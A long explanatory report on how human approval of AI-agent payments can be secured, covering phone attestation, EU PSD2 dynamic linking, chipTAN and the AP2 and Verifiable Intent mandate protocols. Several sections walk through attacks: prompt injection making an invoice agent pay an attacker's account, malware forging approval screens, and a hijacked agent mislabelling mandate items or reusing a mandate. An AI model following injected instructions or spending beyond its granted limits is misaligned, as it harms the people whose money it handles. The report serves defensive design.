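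- If the text doesn't fit on the screen, the phone cancels the request.

Protected Confirmation's screen-sharing rule stops an agent on a laptop from approving requests through a mirrored phone. Some computers can mirror a phone and send taps back to it, which would let the agent open an ordinary approval app and press "accept".

The text and extra data can total up to 6,144 bytes, while Auth0 limits a binding message to 64 characters. But the text must also fit on one screen, so a prompt containing a long shell command would fail. That is safer than truncating the command, which would let the manager approve it after reading only the beginning.

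Google supplied sample code for much of this, but not for the parts that take the most work, the secure display and secure input that the feature needs. The Android Open Source Project states that its sample "provides neither", and Google named the sample's input method `NotSoSecureInput`. Each manufacturer had to implement both parts for its own screens and touch controllers.

### Why Google moved to retire it

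Google gave its reasons in the commit message for the Android Open Source Project's *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation*. Manufacturers needed a substantial amount of display code inside the TEE for each device, which was expensive to maintain, and they had no common version to share. App developers had also not adopted the feature.

Google wrote that developers could establish a user's intent in other ways, such as with keys that work only after the user authenticates. It conceded that these methods were "less secure than Trusted UI", the protected screen, but more widespread. It also said it was exploring alternatives that manufacturers could afford.

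These costs and incentives reinforced each other. Manufacturers paid for the display code on every model, while banks and other services got most of the benefit. A bank that used the feature protected only the customers whose phones supported it and had to build a second system for the rest. The proposals to show transaction text through WebAuthn failed in a similar way. Hardware wallets avoid this problem because their customers pay specifically for the trusted screen.

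The feature's official status is less clear than Google's reasons for deprecating it. OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, a record kept by a volunteer project that builds its own version of Android, shows that the deprecation notices were later removed. The stated reason was to "fix inadvertent partial deprecation". The removal seems meant to correct an incomplete change rather than revive the feature, because the record contains no objection to Google's points about cost and low adoption.

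Google's developer reference page, last updated on 13 February 2026, still describes the prompt and does not mark it as deprecated, so developers can still call it on phones that support it. According to the page, the prompt may be unavailable while accessibility services are running, which could exclude users who rely on a screen reader. Few phones support the prompt and Google has already tried to withdraw it, so a company shouldn't make its payment approvals depend on it.

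### What phones can prove today

The remaining methods each cover part of what Protected Confirmation did. Some add evidence about the app or the operating system.

**Hardware key attestation.** An Android phone can issue a certificate for a newly created key, signed by its secure hardware. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* distinguishes three places where a key can be kept: ordinary software, the TEE, and StrongBox, a separate chip that also resists physical attacks. The certificate lists the restrictions on the key, such as whether using it requires a fingerprint, and marks which ones the hardware enforces.

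The certificate also describes the phone's operating system, including its security patch level and whether the phone started with software that the manufacturer had signed. This information dates from when the phone created the key, so if the manager enrolled the key in January, the certificate can't show that the phone was free of malware in June. The gateway could ask for a new key and certificate every few weeks, but even a new certificate describes the software that the phone loaded at startup, so it wouldn't reveal malware that broke into the kernel afterwards.

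The certificate is weaker evidence about the app than about the key. It names the app that may use the key, but that name comes from Android, not from the secure hardware, so a compromised Android could give the wrong name.

An app can create a key that signs only after a successful fingerprint or face check. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) explains that the sensor connects directly to secure hardware, which compares the fingerprint and issues a signed token. Android only relays the token to KeyMint. This is much stronger than an app relying on a yes-or-no result from Android, because malware can change that result.

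Two settings affect how much the signature proves. A developer can require a fingerprint for each signature or allow signatures for a short time after each check. During that time, malware could have the key sign a second payment without another check, so payment approvals should require a fingerprint for each signature. The developer also decides whether to accept a PIN instead of a fingerprint. The user types the PIN into a screen drawn by Android, and Google acknowledges that an attacker who controls the operating system can record and reuse it.

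Google's Play Integrity service lets an app's server check whether the app is the version that Google Play distributed and whether it is running on a certified Android device. This helps a company reject altered copies of its approval app, but it doesn't show that a person approved anything.

With App Attest on Apple devices, an app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, and Apple certifies it. The app can then attach a signed assertion to each request to the server. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* presents this as a defence against modified apps that send false data or skip security checks. The assertion covers a hash chosen by the app, so it could include the action digest. But the app can produce the assertion without a user gesture, and App Attest can't reliably identify a phone whose operating system has been compromised.

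Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical connection between a button and the Secure Enclave. Apple designed it so that even software in the kernel can't imitate a press. Every iPhone since the iPhone X and every Mac with Apple's own chips has it, and Apple uses it to confirm Apple Pay transactions. It is the closest common equivalent to the button on a hardware wallet, but it lacks the wallet's trusted screen. Apple presents it as part of its own services, so a company's approval app probably can't use it for the company's invoices.

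| Method | Key | App | Operating system | Gesture | Displayed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android key attestation | Yes | Only as Android reports it | Yes, as it started up | Only that the key requires one | No |
| Key unlocked by a biometric | Only with attestation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Play Integrity | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| App Attest | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Apple's secure intent | No | No | No | Yes | No |
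| Protected Confirmation | Only with attestation | No | Not needed for the display | Yes | Yes |

A company can combine several of these. On Android, it could require an attested key in StrongBox, a fingerprint for every signature and a Play Integrity verdict, but the last column would still be "No" for that combination.

### A genuine phone with a false screen

Suppose the manager has a new phone with the genuine approval app and an attested key that requires a fingerprint. An attacker has hijacked the invoice agent and exploited a flaw in the phone's operating system after the phone booted.

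1. The agent asks to pay 4,800 euros to the attacker's account.
2. The gateway builds an accurate description from the tool call and sends it to the phone with the action digest.
3. Malware on the phone replaces the attacker's account number on the screen with the supplier's. It leaves the digest alone.
4. The manager reads the supplier's details and gives a fingerprint.
5. The key signs the digest of the attacker's payment, and the gateway accepts it.

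The evidence genuinely shows that the key never left the hardware, the app is the right one, and the manager touched the sensor. But none of it covers the payment details shown on screen, which the ordinary operating system drew. According to Google's paper, the fingerprint token ensures that the hardware authorises only "the exact signature the user has approved". More precisely, the token ties one fingerprint to one signature.

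Protected Confirmation would have stopped the attack in step 3. The phone would have signed the text the manager saw, which contained the supplier's account number, and the gateway would have detected that this number didn't match the attacker's.

This attack is much harder than attacking a passkey prompt on the agent's own laptop, because the attacker has to compromise both the agent and the manager's phone. A company can reasonably accept that risk for a 4,800-euro invoice. For a transfer the size of Bybit's, attackers have a strong incentive to break into both devices, so a dedicated device with its own screen is justified. The risk rises if the agent runs on the approver's phone, since an attacker may then need to compromise only that phone.

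Google's paper argues that as software agents do more, services need to distinguish human actions from automated ones. It calls for hardware that can tie signatures to explicit human confirmation, but does not mention Protected Confirmation. It also argues for keeping PIN screens and biometric systems outside the part of the phone that undergoes the strictest security certification, because they have been too complex to evaluate at that level. A trusted display would face a similar obstacle, in addition to the cost of building it.

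### Old phones and modified systems

A gateway that requires attestation has to reject some working phones. Android did not require phones to support attestation until version 8. On phones that launched before version 7, Android usually produces a certificate in software and signs it with a key from its public source code. According to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, an attacker could have made such a certificate.

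The gateway must check certificates itself, even those from real hardware, instead of trusting the phone's result. It also has to read the right part of the certificate chain, because an attacker can add certificates with false information about a key. Google recommends its own verification library, which handles cases that custom programs often miss.

Some older phones use attestation keys that manufacturers installed at the factory, and some of these keys have leaked. An attacker with a leaked key can make a software key appear to be in hardware. Google normally revokes leaked keys within several days of discovering them, but it may take longer if many phones would be affected. Each batch of at least 100,000 phones shared one key to protect privacy, so revoking a key can cut off that many owners. Newer phones create their own attestation keys, which Google certifies over the internet, so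 Google can revoke a single phone. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method.

Owners who install a different operating system present another problem. Android's certificate distinguishes four states at startup:

| State | Meaning | Reasonable response by the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The manufacturer's software passed the check | Accept, if the patches are recent |
| Self-signed | The software passed a check against a key that the owner installed | Accept only systems that the company has approved |
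| Unverified | The owner has unlocked the phone, so anyone could have modified the software | Reject |
| Failed | The software did not pass the check | Reject |

A self-signed system may be more secure than the manufacturer's version, especially if the manufacturer no longer issues updates. The certificate includes a hash of the owner's key, so a company could keep a list of particular systems it allows, though maintaining the list is probably not worthwhile for a handful of employees.

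A genuine phone can still run outdated software. The German interior ministry's *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept* describes how the country's digital identity wallet will collect verified information about the phone's model, operating system and patch level. The concept also supplements the platform's attestation with separate checks of the app while it runs. A company could use the same information to block approvals from phones with known flaws.

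### Dependence on Google and Apple

Phone attestation brings two companies into the approval process. If an Android certificate leads to a root other than Google's, Google makes no claim about the hardware. Manufacturers may create their own roots, although Google knows of none that have.

A change at Google can therefore disrupt a company's approvals. In February 2026, Google began using a new root certificate, and from 10 April, phones with the newer attestation method used only that root. Bayton, a site about managing Android devices, listed the workplace systems that needed updating, including device management systems and identity providers. A gateway that had not been updated to trust the new root would have rejected new certificates from genuine phones.

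Apple's service can also fail. In *App Attest Suddenly Failing in Production*, on the Apple Developer Forums, a developer reported errors from Apple's server, and an Apple engineer advised requesting attestation only once per installation. The phone generates later assertions without contacting Apple. In *Questions About App Attestation Rate Limiting and AppID-Level Quotas*, on the same forums, an engineer recommended staying below 100 attestation calls a second. A single company's managers will never reach that rate, but a bank that releases a new app to millions of customers might.

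The company should therefore enrol phones before it needs them. If a manager tries to enrol a new phone an hour before a payment is due and the attestation service is down, the gateway has to delay the payment or accept weaker evidence. If it accepts weaker evidence, an attacker could try to exploit that by pretending that attestation had failed.

### Personal phones at work

Many managers would approve payments on their own phones, so privacy matters. An Android attestation can include the phone's serial number and its IMEI, which identifies the phone to mobile networks. A company might want these to check that a key belongs to a particular phone, but it doesn't need them to confirm that the key is in hardware.

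Google has reduced how much an ordinary attestation reveals. Phones with the newer method use separate attestation keys for each app and currently replace them every 14 days, so two services can't easily tell they are dealing with the same phone. For personal phones, the company could register the key in person and request no hardware identifiers, but it would still learn the patch level and whether the owner had unlocked the bootloader.

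Employees can also replace or reset their phones without telling the company. A factory reset destroys the secret that protects the phone's keys, so the manager has to enrol again. The new enrolment needs the same safeguards as the first, because an attacker's own phone would also pass attestation.

Some employees will have phones that are too old, run a modified system or lack Google's services, and others may object to using a personal phone for company payments. The company can give these approvers a work phone, which costs more than an app but lets the company control updates and keep agents and unnecessary apps off the device. For someone who approves large transfers, a phone used only for approvals also leaves malware fewer ways to reach the screen.

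## European bank payments, where the approval covers amount and payee

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical standards for approving payments under PSD2, the EU's 2015 payment services directive. Article 5 requires dynamic linking for online payments, which means the bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the approval is valid only for those two values. Some banks have met the rule with a separate card reader and others with a phone app.

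### What the law requires

PSD2 requires strong customer authentication, which means the bank asks for at least two of these three kinds of evidence: something only the customer knows (such as a PIN), something only the customer has (such as a card), and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). Under Article 4 of the regulation, this evidence produces an authentication code that the bank may accept only once. The code must be impossible to forge or work out from earlier codes. The bank must also block the customer, at least temporarily, after no more than five failed attempts in a row.

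For remote payments, Article 5 adds four requirements:

- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to when starting the payment.
- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to that original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or payee makes the code invalid.

The bank must also prevent tampering with the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen from when it generates the code until the payer uses it. An action digest protects only what the user signs, so the European rule, as written, is stricter.

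The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology for the code, which can be a one-time password, a digital signature or another cryptographic proof. According to a published answer from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafted the standards, a bank can compute the code on its own server instead of on the payer's device and send it to the customer's phone. This still stops someone from changing the amount, but an auditor then has only the bank's records.

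The code need not cover the invoice number, and Articles 4 and 5 set no expiry time for the code. Article 5 refers to the payee's "identity" without specifying whether the screen must show a name or an account number. If the screen showed only the name, as Secure Payment Confirmation does, the payer would not see that the account had been substituted.

Since 9 October 2025, a separate rule has required banks in the euro area to offer a check of the payee's name on euro transfers, as The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports. The check should warn the payer if the attacker's account is in a different name, but the payer can still go ahead.

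The rule is looser for a batch of payments, where the code has to match the total and the list of payees. Read literally, the rule doesn't tie each payee to a particular amount, so a hijacked agent could move money from one payee on the list to another without changing the total. A company that lets an agent prepare batches should have its gateway compute a digest of the whole list, including each amount.

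### Payments that need no code

Banks may skip strong authentication for some payments, such as those that the bank's risk analysis rates as low-risk and those to payees the customer has listed as trusted. They may also skip it for remote payments of up to 30 euros, within limits on the number or combined value of these payments.

The trusted list would suit an invoice agent, since the manager could approve each supplier once. A hijacked agent could then overpay a supplier or pay the same invoice twice, but it couldn't pay a new account without another approval. Adding a supplier to the list requires strong authentication, but Article 5 is written for payments, so it doesn't clearly require the bank to tie that approval to the new account number. The bank or the company's gateway should do so anyway, because a mistake here affects every later payment to that supplier.

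The company's payments may not go through this procedure. Article 17 lets banks exempt dedicated corporate payment systems if regulators are satisfied that those systems are equally secure. If the company's bank uses this exemption, the gateway's approval request may be the only one that shows the manager this particular payment.

### A card reader with its own screen

chipTAN is a German method that uses a small card reader. A TAN, or transaction number, is the code a customer enters to approve a payment. With chipTAN, the manager would pay the invoice like this:

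1. The manager enters the payment on the bank's website.
2. The manager puts a bank card into the reader and scans a pattern on the computer's screen, or types in the payment data.
3. The reader shows the payment data on its own screen.
4. After the manager confirms, the reader and the card's chip compute a TAN from the data.
5. The manager types the TAN into the website, and the bank checks that it fits the payment.

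If malware on the laptop sends the attacker's payment to both the bank and the reader, the reader will show the attacker's account number. If it sends the attacker's payment to the bank but the supplier's details to the reader, the resulting TAN won't be valid for the payment at the bank. Malware can read the TAN as it passes through the laptop in step 5, but can't use it for a different payment.

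The chipTAN reader is a trusted display for payments. It has no internet connection and accepts very little input, so an attacker has almost no way to alter what it shows. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv, 2022) reports that the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, considers chipTAN the only method that withstands every attack scenario the agency examined. The BSI has long warned against TANs sent by text message.

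Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, rates the security of chipTAN and other methods with a separate reader as "very high" and that of approval apps as "high". It adds that these methods are safer only if customers use two devices, such as a computer and a phone.

### Approval and banking on the same phone

An approval app replaces the reader with software. The bank sends the payment details to the app, which displays them for the customer to confirm. If the customer started the payment on a laptop, an attacker has to compromise both the laptop and the phone running the app to falsify both the payment and the approval screen.

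Mobile banking removes this obstacle, because the customer can start and approve a payment on one phone. The two steps may take place in separate apps or in a single one. Article 9 of the regulation allows this but requires that a breach of one authentication element not compromise the others. For a device with several uses, such as a phone, the bank must take three kinds of precaution:

- It uses separate secure execution environments on the device.
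- It has ways to ensure that nobody has altered the software or the device, which phone attestation can partly provide.
- It limits the consequences if someone has altered them.

Article 9 doesn't require a second device or a trusted display, so the phone's operating system may draw both the screen where the payment starts and the screen where the customer approves it.

Vincent Haupert and Tilo Müller, security researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), investigated this weakness in *AppTAN (In)Security*, which evaluated pushTAN, the approval app of the German savings banks. Their attack showed that pushTAN was considerably less secure than its predecessors, according to FAU's *An easy target for hackers* (2015). A year later, they described an attack on the apps of several German banks that manipulated transactions when the banking and approval apps were on the same phone.

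Applied to the invoice, such an attack could work as follows:

1. The manager enters the supplier's account number in the banking app.
2. Malware replaces it with the attacker's number before the payment reaches the bank.
3. The bank sends the attacker's details to the approval app, as Article 5 requires.
4. The malware replaces them on the screen with the supplier's details.
5. The manager approves, and the bank receives a valid code for the attacker's payment.

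The bank correctly links the code to the amount and payee, but the protection of the displayed information fails, and the bank can't observe that failure from its server.

According to the researchers' project page for *On App-based Matrix Code Authentication in Online Banking*, approval apps in general probably share these weaknesses. Besides manipulation, the page lists replication, in which an attacker copies the approval app to another device. It describes approval apps as even more dangerous when the banking app is on the same phone, though how much more depends on how the bank built the apps.

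These attacks show what malware can do once it has enough control of a phone, but not how often criminals succeed. They date from 2015 to 2018, so banks and phone makers have had time to improve their defences. OneSpan, which sells authentication software, responded with *Mitigating Transaction Manipulation Attacks against App-based Authentication Schemes* (2016). Better app protection makes the attacks harder, but the display still depends on the phone's operating system.

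| What the attacker controls | Card reader | App on a separate phone | Both apps on one phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop where the payment starts | Reader shows the altered payment | Phone shows the altered payment | Not applicable |
| The phone's operating system | No effect | Can falsify the approval screen | Can alter the payment and falsify the approval screen |
| Only the text of the invoice | Reader shows the attacker's account | Phone shows the attacker's account | Phone shows the attacker's account |

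In the last row, which describes prompt injection, the manager still has to recognise the wrong account number.

### Why banks moved to apps

By 2022, approval apps had become the standard in Germany. In a vzbv survey of 25 providers, pushTAN-style apps were the only method that all of them offered. Five also offered an app that scans an image to produce the TAN.

Haupert and Müller say the banks wanted better security and usability, which dedicated hardware could not deliver together. Customers wanted to pay from their phones, and having to carry a card reader makes that much less convenient. Cost also mattered. In *On App-based Matrix Code Authentication in Online Banking*, they note that phones are valued as a cheap, accessible second factor, but worry that phones are replacing stronger protection from dedicated hardware.

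The choice is reasonable for a bank with millions of customers, many of whom make small payments and would lose or forget a reader. But a company where three managers approve an agent's payments from their desks needs only three readers, and each approval may release thousands of euros. If its bank still supports a method like chipTAN, the extra minute per payment is worth spending to get a screen that malware on the laptop or phone can't change.

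### Whether people notice a changed account number

A trusted screen helps only if the payer checks the payment details. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) studied banks that approve each payment through a separate channel. At the time, banks commonly texted customers the payment details and a code to copy into the website. The researchers concluded that this stopped some attacks but left customers vulnerable to other obvious ones.

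Mohammed AlZomai, then at Queensland University of Technology, reported that one in five transactions was vulnerable to obvious attacks. Customers failed to notice that the account number in the message differed from the one they intended to pay. He attributed the problem more to usability and human error than to a technical flaw. Customers needed only the code to finish the payment, so they could copy it without reading the account number.

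If one in five bank customers failed, about four in five noticed. That is a much higher rate than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, but the tasks were very different. The customers had a specific account number to compare with the message, while the testers had to judge for themselves whether a command was dangerous.

The finance manager is worse off than the bank customers, because the agent entered the payment and the manager may never have seen the supplier's real account number. Comparing the screen with the invoice doesn't help if the attacker changed the number on the invoice, so the manager has to check the screen against the company's supplier records.

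The gateway can make this comparison itself and show a warning such as "This account differs from the one used for the last six payments to Example Supplies." The warning would probably help more than the account number alone, which managers might stop reading after a few weeks.

### What the fraud figures show

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from 3.5 billion euros in 2023 to 4.2 billion in 2024, according to the EBA's announcement of a joint report with the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025). The fraud rate stayed roughly stable, at about 0.002% of the value of all transactions.

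The total combines two kinds of fraud that call for different defences. In one, a criminal makes a payment without the customer's approval, for example with stolen card details or a stolen login. In the other, the criminal persuades the customer to approve the payment, for example by posing as the bank.

EBA finds that strong authentication remains effective against the types of fraud it was designed to stop, especially for card payments. It also finds that manipulation of payers is increasing and needs new countermeasures. The law firm A&O Shearman reports these changes by payment method:

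| Payment method | Fraud in 2024 | Change from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit transfers | 2.5 billion euros | Up 24% |
| Cards | 1.3 billion euros | Up 4% |

The faster growth for transfers is consistent with more manipulation, but criminals also make transfers with stolen logins, so the growth isn't a measure of manipulation. Card fraud is more frequent than other kinds, which A&O Shearman sees as a sign that criminals may be exploiting the exemptions from strong authentication.

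Payment Expert (2025) reports that strongly authenticated transfers can have higher fraud rates than other transfers. The joint report suggests that banks apply strong authentication more consistently to large or risky payments, which attract more fraud. Directly comparing the two rates therefore doesn't measure the value of authentication.

A payment that an agent requests because of a tampered invoice has features of both kinds of fraud. The attacker deceives the agent, and the manager then gives a genuine approval. To the bank, this looks like a customer who was tricked.

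Payment Expert also notes that customers bear more of the fraud losses than banks do, especially for credit transfers. A company therefore shouldn't assume its bank will refund a payment the manager approved.

### The next Payment Services Regulation

The EU is close to replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted its position in late October 2026. The European Parliament's economic affairs committee then backed the regulation by 45 votes to two. The full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December and could still amend or reject the text by an absolute majority of its members.

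Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force. The Paypers calculates that the main fraud rules would apply between November 2028 and January 2029 if the EU publishes the regulation between mid-January and the end of March 2027.

The Council of the European Union's April 2026 compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps dynamic linking, so authentication for remote payment orders must still link the transaction to a specific amount and payee. The EBA would have a year from the regulation's entry into force to submit new technical standards, so the detailed replacements for Articles 5 and 9 don't exist yet.

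Two provisions would affect approval devices. Banks would not be allowed to make authentication depend on a smartphone unless the customer had agreed to a service available only through an app. They would have to offer a free method suited to each customer, but would not have to supply the device. This would keep alternatives to phone apps available, but they might not have a screen like chipTAN's.

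Phone makers would also have to give payment companies fair access to the hardware and software features needed to process payments securely. Banks might use this requirement to request access to features such as Apple's protected button connection.

The regulation would extend refunds to consumers who pay a criminal posing as their bank. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) explains that the consumer would have to report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police, and that the bank could refuse if it proved fraud or gross negligence by the consumer. These refunds would not cover the company's invoice, because the company isn't a consumer and the attacker posed as a supplier.

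### Payments that an agent starts

The authentication articles in the April text contain no separate rule for AI agents. The text mentions artificial intelligence as a tool that banks should use to detect fraud. The duty to authenticate applies when "the payer" places an order, which leaves open how to treat an order that software prepared on the payer's behalf.

*Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, states that the EU has no special regime for payments initiated by AI agents, so PSD2 and its authentication standards govern them. The law firm Ashurst concludes that strong authentication is required when an agent initiates a payment for someone or sets up a mandate that lets a merchant take later payments.

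For the invoice, the manager therefore has to supply the PIN, fingerprint or device. If the company gives the agent the manager's PIN and runs the approval app on a computer the agent controls, the agent can produce a correctly linked code by itself. The bank would then receive a valid approval of 4,800 euros to the right account, even though no person had looked at it.

Article 5 also assumes that the payer agreed to the payee "when initiating the transaction". With an agent, the manager may first see the payee on the approval screen, rather than confirming a payee they had already chosen. Osborne Clarke expects more disputes about whether the user authorised the payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. Dynamic linking provides evidence of the payee and amount but not the timing, so the company's gateway should record when the manager approved the payment and when the gateway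 sent it.

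## Permission signed in advance for agent payments

A user can also approve a payment before the agent has found anything to buy. The user signs a set of limits, such as a merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry date, and the agent later proves that its purchase falls within them. Google announced a protocol for this, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Mastercard followed in March 2026 with Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that both companies had contributed their work to the alliance as a basis for common standards.

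Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how users delegate authority to an agent, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence that others can check. In practice the two overlap, because both define signed statements of what the agent may buy and how it may pay.

### Checkout and payment mandates

AP2 calls these statements mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the card network, the merchant's payment processor and the credential provider, which is the wallet or other service that supplies the means of payment. Each mandate has an open form, which contains limits, and a closed form, which describes one particular purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists these main fields:

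| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the open form | Merchants, items, quantities | Amount, payees, payment instruments, payment dates, frequency, total budget |
| Contents of the closed form | The merchant's signed description of the basket, and a hash of it | The same hash, the payee, the amount and the payment instrument |

The hash does the work of an action digest and also stops an attacker from attaching the Payment Mandate to a different basket.

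Neither mandate has a field for the purpose of a purchase. The agent has to turn "get me to Madrid for the meeting" into a list of acceptable items, and the merchant checks only the list.

### When the user is present

AP2 handles a purchase with the user present as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a description of it.
2. The agent prepares both closed mandates and passes them to the "trusted surface", the program that shows them to the user.
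3. The user reads the final basket and price and authenticates, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs the mandates.
4. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the current basket and starts the payment, and the payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

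This resembles approving a single invoice with a passkey, except that more parties check the result. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout can often replace it, because the user approves the final basket anyway. The mandates are more useful when the user is away.

### When the user is away

Version 0.1 of AP2 covered purchases with the user present. In version 0.2's "human not present" mode, the user signs the two open mandates and leaves. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so only someone with the matching private key can use them.

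When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them together with the open ones. The merchant and the credential provider each check that the signature on the open mandate is valid, that the agent it names signed the closed one, and that the purchase meets every limit. They must run these checks in ordinary code, not with a language model. If their software doesn't recognise a type of limit, they must treat that limit as failed.

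The mandates use a format called SD-JWT, which can replace parts of a signed text with hashes. The agent reveals only the parts that each verifier needs. If the user has allowed five airlines, the one that sells the ticket doesn't have to learn about the other four.

### A flight for under 300 euros before Friday

Suppose that on Monday 7 December a user asks an agent for a flight from Berlin to Madrid that leaves before Friday and costs less than 300 euros. The user also wants to be able to change the ticket, because the meeting might move. In simplified form, the open Checkout Mandate could look like this:

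```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
     "allowed": [{"id": "example_air", "name": "Example Air"}]},
    {"type": "checkout.line_items",
     "items": [{"id": "flight", "quantity": 1, "acceptable_items": [
       {"id": "EX410-0912", "title": "Berlin to Madrid, Wed 9 December"},
       {"id": "EX410-1012", "title": "Berlin to Madrid, Thu 10 December"}]}]}
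  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": "the agent's public key"},
  "exp": 1796947199
}
```

The open Payment Mandate would contain the price limit and a link to the first mandate:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 29999},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
     "allowed": [{"id": "example_air", "name": "Example Air"}]},
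    {"type": "payment.reference",
     "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the open Checkout Mandate"}
  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": "the agent's public key"},
  "exp": 1796947199
}
```

The maximum is 29999 because AP2 defines this limit in cents and allows a price equal to the maximum. Its documentation is inconsistent about the unit, since one example gives a maximum of 100.50. A credential provider that read 29999 as euros would allow a fare of 29,999 euros.

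The `exp` value makes both mandates expire at the end of Thursday UTC. It doesn't control when the plane leaves. AP2 can also limit the payment date, but it has no standard limit for a departure date, so the agent has to list the flights that leave in time.

Three offers from Example Air would have these results:

| Offer | Result |
|---|---|
| Wednesday's flight, changeable, 240 euros | Accepted, and what the user wanted |
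| Wednesday's flight, not changeable, 195 euros | Accepted, although the user wanted a changeable ticket |
| Thursday's flight, changeable, 320 euros | Refused by the credential provider, because 32,000 cents is above the maximum |

The 195-euro ticket passes because the airline in this example uses one item number for every fare on a flight. If each fare had its own number, the agent could have listed only the changeable ones. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) has a similar limitation. Software can enforce the amount, payee and merchant, but a product's name, brand, colour and size are only "informational context".

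After refusing the 320-euro ticket, the credential provider returns a signed receipt with an error, and the agent may try another offer under the same mandate. If a verifier can't determine whether an offer meets the limits, it can return a different error that sends the final basket to the user for approval. Merchants may want this approval when a request is vague. They can use the signed record to judge whether they need further confirmation, as Fourez (2026) of Mastercard explains in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*.

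AP2 allows new types of limit, so a developer could add one for departure dates or fare conditions. But any airline that didn't support it would have to refuse the purchase or ask the user, so the limit would be of little use until many airlines had adopted it.

### Whose key signs the limits

AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to sign a mandate. In one, an issuer that the verifiers trust gives the user a digital credential, and the user's wallet signs with the credential's key. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows the mandate in its app and signs with its own key. Merchants and credential providers must then rely on the company's claim that the user agreed. The company must keep this key away from the agent, which could otherwise sign its own mandates.

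AP2 doesn't require secure hardware for either key. It mentions passkeys and hardware-attested keys only as other possible models. It also doesn't require a trusted display, so malware on the user's phone could falsify the mandate shown on the screen. The trusted surface must not use a language model, but it can be part of the same app as the shopping agent.

Verifiable Intent connects three signed layers, each of which names the key that signs the next:

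| Signed by | Contents | Valid for |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider | The user's identity, part of the card number and the user's device key | About a year |
| User's device key | The limits and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Agent's key | The final purchase | About 5 minutes |

If the user is present, the device key signs the final purchase, the signature is valid for about 15 minutes, and the agent signs nothing. The FIDO Alliance adds that the user has to complete a biometric step before the agent can buy. Mastercard's overview leaves key provisioning and management out of scope, so the term "device key" doesn't guarantee that the key stays on the user's phone. A bank that needs a device-bound key should ask for attestation.

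### Who describes the purchase to the user

The shopping agent assembles the mandates, so it can also try to mislead the user about them. In AP2's sample request to a wallet, one part defines the confirmation screen, which offers a Holland Lop rabbit for 150 dollars, and the other contains the mandates that the user will sign. A hijacked agent could describe the rabbit in the first part and put a different purchase in the second. To prevent this, the wallet has to build the screen from the mandates or check that the two parts match. The user's signature covers both, so an investigator could find a mismatch later, but the merchant may have shipped the goods by then.

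A subtler problem with open mandates is that each acceptable item has a number and a title, but the merchant matches only the number. In the flight example, a hijacked agent could put the title "Berlin to Madrid, Wed 9 December" next to the number of a different flight. A user who relied on the title would then unknowingly sign a mandate for that other flight.

When the user is present, the merchant has already signed a description of the basket, and the trusted surface can show that description instead of the agent's text. When the user signs limits in advance, there is no basket yet, so the trusted surface would have to look up each item number in the merchant's catalogue, which AP2 doesn't require.

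### What a hijacked agent can still spend

Google designed AP2 on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the limits are there to contain the damage. An attacker who controls the agent in the flight example can pick the less convenient flight or pay 299.99 euros for a seat worth 150, but can't buy a laptop or pay another company. The agent knows the maximum, so a dishonest seller might trick it into revealing the figure and then raise the price to match.

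For repeated payments, the possible loss is the maximum per payment multiplied by the number of payments. If the company from the invoice example allowed its agent to pay one supplier up to 5,000 euros a month for a year, a hijacked agent could spend 60,000 euros. AP2's budget limit can set a lower total. The company would also have to protect the link between the supplier and its bank account, because AP2 identifies a payee by number, name and website and has no field for a bank account number.

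Even the limit on a single purchase depends on someone keeping a record that the agent has used the mandate. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting the mandate for another purchase unless it has received a signed rejection of the previous one, but a hijacked agent might ignore this rule. AP2 suggests keeping the agent's key in ordinary code that checks each purchase before signing. It allows credential providers, networks and payment processors to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require them to. If none of them did, the agent could buy both listed flights for a total of 599.98 euros. Users are therefore safer with a credential provider that keeps track of used mandates.

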